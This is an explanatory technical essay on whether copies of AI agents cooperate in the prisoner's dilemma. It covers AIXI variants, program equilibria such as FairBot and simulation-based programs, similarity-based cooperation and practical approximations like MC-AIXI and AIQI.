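A world with two identical agents is shorter to describe than a world with two different ones, because the description needs the agent's program only once. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior should therefore give copies a large weight α. In support, they report a general theorem that the prior used by AIXI-like agents, which gives shorter programs more weight, always links the agent's policy to its environment, whichever universal computer defines program length. Some universes in the prior have arbitrarily high functional similarity.

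The theorem makes it hard to defend a prior with no link. But the link may still be far too weak for cooperation, even though worlds with copies have shorter descriptions. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a world with two different agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, and a world with two copies takes about 1,000 plus *b* bits for the instruction "use the same program again". Each world with copies therefore has vastly more weight than each world with two different agents, but there are also vastly more worlds with different agents. When we add up the weights, the 1,000 bits cancel, and the odds in favour of copies are only about 2⁻ᵇ to 1.

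In the repeated game, copies eventually cooperate if α/(1 − α) is greater than *m*∞, the prior weight of policies that defect as long as the other player does. The instruction "use the same program again" therefore has to be shorter, in bits, than the hypothesis that the other player keeps defecting. In the earlier example *m*∞ was 0.05, which corresponds to about 4.3 bits. If the instruction takes 4 bits, the copies come to cooperate, and if it takes 5, they defect forever. "Always defect" is also a very short program, so simplicity alone doesn't determine which hypothesis wins.

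*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about agents with a reflective oracle, which lets programs reason about each other's probabilities. It compares a single mixture over actions and percepts with the product of two separate mixtures, as used by Self-AIXI. Each mixture contains the other as one of its hypotheses, so their probabilities differ by at most a constant factor, however long the history. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and the agent with the single mixture can learn that it isn't. Wyeth regards the choice between them as an inductive bias that makes surprisingly little difference. This is reasonable over a long life, but in a single twin dilemma a constant factor can change which move the agent chooses, because no later evidence arrives to outweigh it.

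### Learning from actions that no program can predict

The most direct way to build an embedded AIXI is to treat its actions and percepts as one sequence and use the usual simplicity prior to predict both. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI* and show that it loses something AIXI has. They test it on their echoing environment, which is closely related to the mirror.

Joint AIXI's beliefs shift towards the programs that best predicted its actions, even when those programs are worse at predicting its percepts. Its own choices are harder to compute than anything on its list of programs, so none of those programs has to predict them correctly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole run of echoes shrinks to zero. This can't happen in AIXI's mixture.

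The failure concerns action sequences that an adversary picked to cause it, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's confidence in the echo can repeatedly drop below some level short of certainty, but the drop may be small, and cooperation in the twin dilemma needs only a match probability above 3/4.

Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 solves part of the problem, because joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is not known whether anything similar holds for environments with randomness. The guarantee also covers only the actions that the agent takes, so a copy that always defects becomes certain that the other copy defects when it does, but may never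 learn what the other copy would do if it cooperated.

The more thorough solution is to enlarge the list of hypotheses until it contains the agent. Meulemans and colleagues do this for embedded agents with a reflective oracle, and also with a new device called the *reflective universal inductor*. The new device answers questions only about the predictions of one mixture, which averages over programs that may themselves consult the device. It gives programs that get stuck no share in the prediction, which is more natural than assigning their missing probability arbitrarily, as a reflective oracle does. However, it requires every agent to use the same prior, which exact copies do anyway. Each agent may also consult the device only a limited number of times per action, so it can only approximate a best plan.

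With either device, the agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition in a class that contains all computable universes. They then converge to a version of the subjective embedded equilibrium that allows each agent a private history. As before, the equilibrium may be cooperation or defection.

Wyeth combines a reflective oracle with action-evidential reasoning that looks only one step ahead and relies on the agent's self-model for everything after that. He chose this because an agent that plans its whole future assumes it will be in control throughout. His example is a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

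The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself when it should. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that wants to reach another island and could easily swim there. It thinks it might choose to sink after jumping in, so it never jumps and never learns that it would have swum. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this failure can be permanent. For any fixed number of planning steps, there are a computable environment and a universal computer with which the agent never comes to follow its best plan. The result also covers Self-AIXI and refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that their technical condition would hold in all reasonable cases. Agents whose planning horizon keeps growing avoid the problem. Wyeth tried to show that enough initial self-trust also prevents it, but he has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't normally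 take.

None of this affects a single twin dilemma, where there is no later step to plan. There, the link between the agent's action and its copy's is what matters, and Wyeth expects that link to change how his agent plays against agents known to share its source code. He hasn't studied such games, but he suspects they would require a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle. He also considers what happens if the agent reads its own code and becomes almost sure what it will do. His mixture gives every finite history nonzero probability, so the agent can always condition on the action it doesn't expect to take. He leaves open how the agent behaves as that action's probability approaches zero.

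## Can copies cooperate by reading code or measuring similarity?

Agents without a self-model can still cooperate with their copies if each receives information about the other's program before it moves. Game theorists study this with a setup in which two people, the *principals*, each write a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's code as input, then cooperates or defects. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither principal could gain by submitting a different one.

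Even a principal who follows causal decision theory can have good reason to submit a program that cooperates, because the choice of program causally affects what the opposing program reads and therefore what it does.

### Programs that compare text

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with introducing the general idea and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot.

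Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. If one principal submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the new program gets at most 1, so neither principal can gain by switching. A CliqueBot also never cooperates with a defector.

But a single changed character ends the cooperation. If one principal types an extra space, the texts no longer match, and both programs defect. In a 2026 interview, Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives another example. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The rules mean the same thing, but both programs defect because their texts differ.

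Exact copies pass the test by definition, but learning agents may not remain exact copies. If the comparison includes everything an agent has learned, such as the weights of a neural network, a single difference in what they observe can make two former copies defect. A designer could compare only the original programs, but that is safe only if nothing the agents learn can override the rule.

Tennenholtz also proved that text comparison can support many unequal deals. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, which would earn them 1.2 and 2.4 points on average. Each program defects if the other's text isn't the agreed one, so the first program's principal accepts the deal because refusing would bring only 1 point. Exact copies can't reach such a deal, since identical programs cooperate with the same probability. They can still both defect,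 because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could recognise a cooperative opponent however its code was written. Their program FairBot searches Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms, for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

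It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. Write □*P* for "there is a proof of *P*". The theorem is that

$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA}\vdash(\Box P\to P),\ \text{ then } \mathrm{PA}\vdash P$$

where PA is Peano arithmetic and ⊢ means "proves". The condition looks trivial, since we expect provable statements to be true, but Peano arithmetic can't in general prove this about itself.

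Let *P* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If a proof of *P* exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *P*. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

The argument works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some pairs that use different axioms. It also works for real programs that check only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. But the argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Suppose a program defects whenever it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. By the same reasoning, two copies of it would defect.

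*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a simpler variant by Critch, Dennis and Russell that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, both halves of that sentence are the same statement, so the proof is immediate. This is close to the twin argument for cooperation, except that the programmer wrote it in as a rule.

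FairBot defects against a program that always defects, so each gets 1. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 2, although it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies.

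The second test needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because no proof exists that the defector will cooperate. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent system would prove everything and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore assumes for this test that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

The main practical difficulty is that proving things about most programs is hard, and for a large neural network it may be impossible. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of programs that received each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored that code and played randomly.

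### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also simulate its opponent and copy its move, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018) avoids this in *Robust program equilibrium* by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε, without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. He compares this strategy to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating.

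Two such programs eventually stop because every level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. The probability of exactly *n* simulations is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, so the expected number is

$$\sum_{n\ge 0} n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The average number of simulations is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the chance of needing fifty or more is about 0.5%. The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on up the chain. Both players are therefore certain to cooperate, even if they draw their random numbers independently.

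Another way to see this is to let *q* be the probability that each of two copies cooperates. If they only imitated each other, the requirement would be *q* = *q*, which every probability satisfies. With the way out, it becomes

$$q=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,q$$

whose only solution is *q* = 1. An agent with a reflective oracle could use the same rule without any simulation, by querying the oracle for the opponent's probability and matching it.

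This pair is an equilibrium only if ε is not too large. An opponent that cooperates with probability *q* against this program earns 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q* points on average, so when ε is below one half, it does best by always cooperating. At ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects averages 1.2 points, compared with 2 for one that always cooperates. The program itself averages 0.9 against the defector, slightly less than it would get by always defecting. A smaller ε reduces this loss but requires more simulation.

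The four programs score as follows against different opponents, with ε = 0.1 for the simulator:

| Program | Exact copy | Copy with an extra space | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Simulator** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that simulators and FairBots also cooperate with each other. A simulator playing a FairBot either cooperates outright or copies the FairBot's move, so if the FairBot cooperates, the simulator does too. The FairBot can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that the simulator cooperates, so it cooperates as well. PrudentBot also cooperates with them if its second test allows for the simulator's occasional cooperation with a defector. CliqueBot defects against all of them.

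Exploiting unconditional cooperators is harder for a simulator. It would have to find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the simulator defected, which means running the opponent against a version of the simulator that doesn't exist. Oesterheld also told Filan that exploitation can be a mistake against a clever opponent, who might sometimes submit an unconditional cooperator and sometimes a program that simulates how your program treats unconditional cooperators and cooperates only if yours cooperates with them.

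With three players, the method may run forever when ε is below one half. If each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is then more than one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers. A program that runs a simulation passes on the sequence with its first number or numbers removed. All the simulations then stop when they reach the first number below ε.

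Programs that rely on simulation can, if they share random numbers, support any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, they can't support all of these payoffs. A player can defect with low probability, and the others, simulating it with different random numbers, may disagree about whether it defected and fail to punish it together.

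### Seeing only a similarity score

Agents rarely have full access to each other's code, and companies may have good reasons to keep theirs secret. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies players who see much less. Each principal submits a policy, and each policy receives one number measuring how much the two policies differ, usually with some random noise. A mediator could measure the similarity, or the agents could see that they came from the same code base. An embedded agent, by contrast, has to infer similarity from its own moves and its prior.

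In the simplest case, each principal chooses only a threshold, and its policy cooperates if the reported difference is at or below that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each player, uniformly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate.

Suppose one principal lowers its threshold by 0.2. The gap is now 0.2, so its own policy cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.6, and its partner's when the noise is at most 0.8. With the payoffs used here, the first principal loses 0.4 points because its partner cooperates less, and gains 0.4 by defecting more. It still averages 2, while its partner falls to 1.4. A principal can't raise its own score by changing its threshold, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but small reductions don't lower its score either. If mutual cooperation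 paid 3 and a lone defector got 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, the same reduction would lower its score by 0.2 points.

The shape of the noise also matters. The researchers' results imply that, with these payoffs and normally distributed noise, the two thresholds must be equal and no higher than the most likely noise value. Exact copies then cooperate at most half the time and average at most 1.5 points. They do better than under mutual defection, but cooperate far less reliably than two CliqueBots, which always cooperate.

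The researchers also prove that a suitable difference score can support every outcome that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. Some of these outcomes are unequal, but the unequal ones require an odd score that rates two different policies as identical and a policy as different from its own copy. A second theorem, for games like the prisoner's dilemma, assumes that copies get the lowest difference scores, that the score treats the players alike, and that a high score reveals little about a policy. Under these assumptions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. If one player got less, its principal could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

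### Training networks to use the score

To test whether networks could learn such policies, the researchers built a harder version of the game. Each network's move is a function, which can be pictured as a curve. The network cooperates more the closer its curve is to a "cooperate" curve, and defects more the closer it is to a "defect" curve. Each network gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The difference score is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on random inputs, plus noise.

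In 26 control runs, two randomly initialised networks took turns adjusting their weights to do better against each other. They generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of about −5.26. A network benefits from cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent does the same, and a random network doesn't, so neither network could improve its score by starting to cooperate this way.

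In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately to score well against its own copy and against randomly generated networks. All 28 pairs learned to cooperate at low difference scores and defect more at high ones. The two networks in each pair then trained against each other, and 26 pairs were still partly cooperating afterwards. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two networks' payoffs usually differed by only a few hundredths of a point, which is consistent with the theorem about equal payoffs.

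The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation in the second. The first stage also depended on the designers' choice to train each network to score well when its own weights controlled both players. This objective includes the benefit a network gets from its copy's cooperation, which ordinary policy-gradient learning leaves out. The researchers warn that training against random opponents may not prepare a network for skilled uncooperative ones.

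### What a learner can find for itself

The programs that read code are easier to choose than to invent. Suppose a Q-learner, which estimates the value of each option from past rewards, chooses one of three ready-made programs to submit in each round. Its payoffs are:

| Program submitted | Copy submits "always cooperate" | Copy submits "always defect" | Copy submits CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
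| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

CliqueBot scores the same as "always defect" against the first two programs and one point more against another CliqueBot, so if the copy submits CliqueBot with probability *k*, CliqueBot earns *k* points more on average. Copies that keep experimenting, even independently, have an incentive to switch to it and end up cooperating. In the ordinary game, defecting would earn the same learners one point more than cooperating.

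The advantage is small at first. If both learners prefer to defect and each picks one of the three programs at random a tenth of the time, *k* is only 1/30. If the list contained a hundred differently spelled CliqueBots, each would gain only when the copy submitted the same spelling. A learner that had to write the program character by character would almost never get a reward for a partial attempt.

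Replacing CliqueBot with FairBot removes the spelling problem but creates a learning problem. FairBot earns one point more than "always defect" when the copy also submits FairBot, but one point less when the copy submits "always cooperate". If learners try FairBot and "always cooperate" equally often, FairBot has no average advantage over "always defect". PrudentBot gets the same gain without the loss, so its second test could help with learning as well as with exploiting unconditional cooperators.

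Experiments with agents that see each other's code gave similar results. In 2020 Adrian Hutter (not the Hutter who proposed AIXI) gave learners programs with Oesterheld's simulation rule already built in, leaving only a few numbers to learn. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, learners that only adjusted to their opponent's current program still failed to cooperate, while those that took account of how their opponent would learn succeeded. Reading a whole neural network is harder still, because the reader's input must include at least one number for each weight in the network it reads.

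Language models can already read and write programs, so they don't start from random text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with nearly every name in the code scrambled. Models also wrote programs that analysed their opponents' code, but these programs played ten-round games, in which players can also cooperate by rewarding and punishing earlier moves.

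Glass uses strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. A language model is given both players' texts and determines whether one player shares a sum of money or keeps it all. Among nine strategies, the highest scorer shared only with those that would share with it, and the one that never shared came last. The model had the top strategy share with its own copy, although the strategy's text is equally consistent with both copies refusing. Cooperating also requires a smaller sacrifice than in the twin dilemma, because being shared with once makes up for sharing about five times, compared with twice in the twin dilemma.

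Oesterheld told Filan that language models could also act as partly visible programs, if each player knows the other's prompt but not the other's model weights. He considers this a natural next step, because less information may leave fewer bad equilibria than full access to code. He also thinks it is unclear what these results imply for an agent that must decide for itself. CliqueBot is a good program for a principal to submit, but it follows its rule without weighing the consequences of its moves.

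## Which of these treatments could an approximate agent carry out?

A program with limited time and memory can follow a decision theory only if it can calculate or learn whatever the theory uses to compare actions. Causal decision theory (CDT) requires the least. The agent has to predict which percepts will follow each action when it sets the action freely. Ordinary model-based reinforcement learning does this by trying actions, recording what follows, and fitting a model to the record.

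If the agent picks its trial actions with private random numbers, the trials work like a randomised experiment, so whatever follows one action more often than another is an effect of that action. But a copy that draws the same random numbers takes the same trial action in the same round, and the agent mistakes the match for an effect of its own action.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires predictions conditional on an action, taken from one model that covers both actions and percepts. Large sequence models already predict both, so Meulemans and colleagues treat their embedded agents as an idealised version of agents built on such models. They also point out that engineers usually treat the trained predictor as only a starting point for a policy, which they then improve by model-free reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way doesn't use its predictions to compare its options,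 so it isn't carrying out EDT even though it contains a model that could support it.

An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) must work out what would follow if its own procedure gave a different output. No general algorithm can do this. Even finding the places where the procedure runs is impossible in general, because no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output. A practical agent could count another machine as running its procedure only if the code and the input are identical, but this narrower test is as brittle as CliqueBot's.

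An agent can apply FDT to small games by enumeration once a designer has told it where its procedure runs. It lists every policy, works out the result of using each one everywhere the procedure runs, and keeps the best. The twin dilemma has one input and two policies, worth 2 and 1. In the game that rewards copies for making different moves, odd and even room numbers give two inputs and four policies, and enumeration picks one of the two policies that assign different moves to odd and even rooms. With two moves, each additional input doubles the number of policies, so 10 inputs give 1,024 policies and 30 give more than a billion.

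| Theory | What the agent must compute | Practical source | Difficulty with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Percepts after each freely set action | Model-based learning | Shared random numbers make a match look like an effect |
| **EDT** | Percepts given an action, from one model of both | Sequence prediction | Little data on actions the agent rarely takes |
| **FDT** | Results of changing the procedure's output everywhere | Enumeration of small sets of policies | Someone has to say where the procedure runs |

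### A working approximation of AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical agent derived directly from AIXI. They replaced AIXI's list of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors, and its exhaustive planning with random sampling.

The predictor uses a method called context-tree weighting. It writes actions, observations and rewards as strings of bits and predicts each new bit of a percept from the bits just before it, which are its context. A tree specifies how much context to use, and each leaf of the tree counts the zeros and ones that have followed that context. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the predicted probability of another one is

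$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}$$

Nobody has to choose the tree. The method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, giving larger trees less weight. There are far too many to handle separately, but a recursion on one full tree gives the exact average:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,K_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

*K*ₙ is the probability of the bits seen at node *n*, calculated from the counts there. It is the right probability to use if that context needs no further detail. The product is for the case where the context has to be split according to the bit before it. The computation for each new bit grows only linearly with the depth of the tree.

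The agent adds its own action to the context but never updates any counts with it. Like AIXI, it therefore learns the probability of percepts given actions but does not predict the actions themselves.

To plan, the agent simulates possible futures by drawing percepts from the predictor, spending most of its simulations on actions that have done well so far. It can stop at any time and take the action with the best average result. Veness and colleagues tested it on nine problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, and a simple form of poker, but never against a copy of itself. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock again after winning with it, the agent came close to the best possible score after 10,000 rounds of experience, with 2.5 seconds of search per move.

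In the twin dilemma, if the predictor's percept is one bit, which is 1 if the copy cooperates, and its context is one bit, the agent's current action, there are only two trees. Each starts with a weight of one half. One keeps a single count of the copy's moves, whatever the agent does. The other keeps separate counts for rounds in which the agent cooperated and rounds in which it defected, so it can learn that the copy mirrors the agent.

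Suppose the copies have matched moves and care only about the current round. They defect at first. After ten mutual defections, the two trees have predicted equally well, so their weights haven't changed, and without random actions the agent would defect forever. But Veness and colleagues have their agent take a random action now and then. Suppose this makes both copies cooperate in round 11. The tree with a single count gave that a probability of 1/22 and the tree with separate counts gave it 1/2, so the second tree's weight rises to 11/12.

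| Experience so far | Chance the copy cooperates if the agent does | Same, if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Ten mutual defections | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| Then one mutual cooperation | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.10 |

When the copies explore in step, one accidental cooperation is enough to make the agent prefer to cooperate, and every further match strengthens that preference. If they explore independently, the accident almost always produces a lone cooperator instead. That copy's estimate of the chance that cooperation will be returned falls from 0.27 to 0.11, and both copies keep defecting.

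Veness and colleagues prove that the predictor converges in any environment where the next percept depends, in a fixed way, on the current action and a limited number of recent rounds. A copy that is still learning usually breaks this condition because, as its counts change, it responds differently to the same recent moves. A copy with matched moves satisfies the condition however much it learns, because from the agent's side it only returns the agent's move.

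The planner can make identical copies choose different moves. It samples futures at random and stops when time runs out, so two copies on separate machines may reach different estimates. In the last row of the table, the two values differ by 0.29. With 25 simulations split evenly between the actions, sampling error would make the agent choose defection about one time in six. With 500, the number Veness and colleagues used while their agent was learning, it would almost never do so. Designers who want matched moves would have to give the copies the same random numbers and fix the number of simulations instead of the planning time.

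### What happens if it also predicts its own actions

The easiest way to give this agent a self-model, adding a tree that predicts its action bits, would change nothing in a single twin dilemma. Veness and colleagues' improved predictor already uses a separate tree for each bit of the percept, with independent starting weights. If the action bits also had an independent tree, an action would change only that tree's weights and counts, and the predictions about the copy would stay the same. Self-AIXI has the same limitation for the same reason.

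The agent's move can be evidence about its copy's only if its predictions of the two moves share something. In the simplest case, the agent uses no context and keeps one count for both players' moves, and so assumes that both cooperate with the same unknown probability. It adds the move it is considering to the count before predicting the copy's. With no earlier data, it expects the copy to cooperate with probability 3/4 if it cooperates and 1/4 if it defects. With these payoffs, 3/4 is exactly the threshold for evidential cooperation, so both moves have an expected payoff of 1.5 points and the agent is indifferent.

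Experience then breaks the tie in favour of defection. After *n* rounds in which both copies made the same move, the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}-1$$

After one round of mutual cooperation, for example, cooperating is worth 1.75 and defecting 2.25. The counts already give some information about the shared probability, so one more move adds less. An agent that reasons this way does worse with matched copies than the original agent, which had no self-model but could learn that its copy's move depended on its own.

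A deeper shared tree could also represent the exact match, but it would confuse two patterns. If the bits simply alternate between the agent's moves and the copy's, "the copy repeats my move" and "I repeat the copy's last move" fall under the same context. Veness and colleagues recognised the general problem of losing track of what each bit means, and used separate trees to solve it. But when the agent plays a copy, separate trees with independent weights also remove the evidential link.

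Wyeth and Hutter describe a compromise that an approximate agent could imitate. Each candidate in their mixture may treat the agent's action as evidence about the percept, but each candidate's weight depends only on how well it has predicted percepts. The mixture gives any percept sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's own mixture gives it, so it keeps the guarantee that joint AIXI loses. They remark that it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning while judging them by causal standards. A context-tree agent built this way would come to rely on whichever predictor had best forecast its copy's moves.

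### Predicting returns instead of percepts

AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in February 2026, predicts the *return* from each available action instead of modelling its environment. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over the next *H* steps, rounded down to one of *M* levels. AIQI predicts it with a Bayesian mixture like AIXI's, except that the candidates predict returns. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, except on a small fraction τ of steps, when it acts at random.

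The agent can't calculate the return from a step until *H* steps have passed. AIQI therefore rotates through *N* separate predictors, where *N* is at least *H*. Each predictor handles every *N*th step, so the earlier returns it needs are complete by the time it is used again.

Kim and Lee prove that, with probability one, AIQI eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value if its candidates include the true distribution of returns given its own behaviour. No deterministic agent, AIXI included, can meet this standard in general when ε is below 1/4. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof requires AIQI to explore at most once in 1,000 steps, distinguish at least 1,000 levels of return over 66 steps, and use at least 104 predictors. The theorem doesn't limit how long AIQI takes to reach the standard.

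The guarantee implies different behavior against a copy depending on how the copies explore. If they share random bits, the best policy is to cooperate, as in the mirror environment, but if they explore independently, the best policy in a single round is to defect. Suppose AIQI discounts future rewards almost completely and ε is 0.01 on its reward scale of 0 to 1, which equals 0.03 points in the twin dilemma. Since a wrong move loses 1 point in either case, AIQI eventually defects in at most about 3% of rounds against a copy that shares its random bits, and cooperates in at most about 3% against one that explores independently.

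Simple Q-learners that explore independently can do better than this against each other, averaging about 1.89 points, because they mix up periods when the partner was cooperating with periods when it wasn't. AIQI conditions its predictions on the whole history, so it can learn to tell those periods apart. It then learns that defecting earns one point more in both, and these better predictions lower its score to about 1.

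AIQI also learns the value of actions under whatever behaviour produced its data. Kim and Lee construct an example in which the top reward requires the same action at every step of an episode, but the agent learns from another policy that usually deviates after starting correctly. AIQI therefore undervalues the correct start and keeps avoiding it, even when it could complete the plan. A single game has no later steps, but old data could still mislead AIQI about its opponent. Data from copies with shared random bits would lead it to expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it would cooperate with a stranger until new evidence corrected those estimates.

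Kim and Lee tested a computable version that uses context-tree weighting to predict returns. They compared it with Veness and colleagues' agent on biased rock-paper-scissors, simple poker and a small grid maze, running each experiment eight times. Neither agent played against a copy of itself. Kim and Lee's agent did better with the same limited computing time because it skips the search, though Veness and colleagues' agent can reach the best possible scores with orders of magnitude more computation.

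### Answers that arrive only in the limit

Reflective AIXI, the variant that can represent its own copy, depends on an oracle that a program can approximate in the limit but cannot compute. Wyeth and Hutter note that this gives reflective AIXI an *anytime algorithm*, a procedure we can stop at any time to get its current best answer. They consider this better than any result proved for AIXI itself.

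One simple procedure of this kind guesses whether a given program will run forever. It answers "forever" until the program stops, and then changes its answer. It makes at most one change and is always right in the end, but someone who reads "forever" after a year can't tell whether that answer is final. The search for a reflective oracle may change its answers many times.

The twin dilemma with known payoffs doesn't require this wait. An agent that holds its copy's move fixed defects whatever it predicts the copy will do, so an early, inaccurate estimate leads to the same choice as a final one. The wait matters in games where the choice depends on the estimate. For example, in the game that pays copies 2 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B, the agent should choose A only if it thinks its copy will choose A with probability above 1/3. Copies that stop the search at different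 stages may use different estimates and fail to coordinate, even though they run the same program.

Veness and colleagues' planner is also an anytime procedure, but its error for a single round is easy to estimate because each action's value is an average of random samples. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the typical error. No comparable estimate exists for the oracle search. Wyeth and Hutter also note the more general limitation that reflective AIXI still models an agent with unlimited computation, and that it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program.

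### Two theories built for limited agents

In Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality, the learner tests hypotheses that promise rewards, so it doesn't have to predict its copy or represent itself. The hypotheses have to be efficiently computable, so a learner with limited resources can run them.

The theory implies that copies with matched moves cooperate. The hypothesis "cooperate and get 2" is right every time the learner tests it, because the copy cooperates in the same round. Whenever the learner tests "defect and get 3", both copies defect and get only 1. In the long run, the learner must average at least the reward that a reliable hypothesis predicts. Here that is 2 points, the most that matched copies can earn, so they cooperate in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. They need no prior weight on a mirror environment beyond having this simple hypothesis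 on their list.

In the theory, two learners whose moves can differ are able to converge to any outcome that gives each of them strictly more than it could guarantee itself. This is a version of what game theorists call a folk theorem. Mutual cooperation qualifies, because it gives each learner 2 and each could guarantee itself only 1, but so do many unequal outcomes, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a particular pair will reach. The results concern only the long run, so they don't predict the move in a game played only once.

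*Infra-Bayesian haggling* is a more recent idea for repeated games, and so far it exists mainly as an informal sketch. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the other player's behaviour and leave the rest open. The agent values its options by the worst case the hypothesis allows. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses and picks one under which its best policy has the highest worst-case reward. It follows that policy until an observation contradicts the hypothesis, then picks again from those that remain.

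In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore start with ambitious hypotheses, in which the other cooperates while they defect. Both defect, so both reject those hypotheses. They then lower their demands step by step until both players' demands can be met at once.

Patient copies that share their random draws must end up cooperating, as long as their list of hypotheses includes "if I cooperate, the other cooperates". Any hypothesis that predicts an average above 2 requires the copy to cooperate at some point while the agent defects. This never happens, so the agent eventually rejects all of them. "If I cooperate, the other cooperates" predicts an average of 2, and matched moves never contradict it. Any other hypothesis that predicts 2 survives only if the agent actually averages 2 while following it, which matched copies can do only by cooperating in nearly every round.

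If the copies draw independently, they need another way to start cooperating at the same time. The proposal uses "password" hypotheses, under which the other player will cooperate for as long as the agent does, once the agent has played a certain sequence of moves. Two players lock into cooperation if they finish their passwords together. Suppose the hypotheses have up to 20 states and a tenth of the weight is on passwords. Each player then finishes a password about once every 200 rounds, so the pair has about 40,000 combinations of timing. There are about a million passwords of that length, so the players would probably finish one together before running out of passwords.

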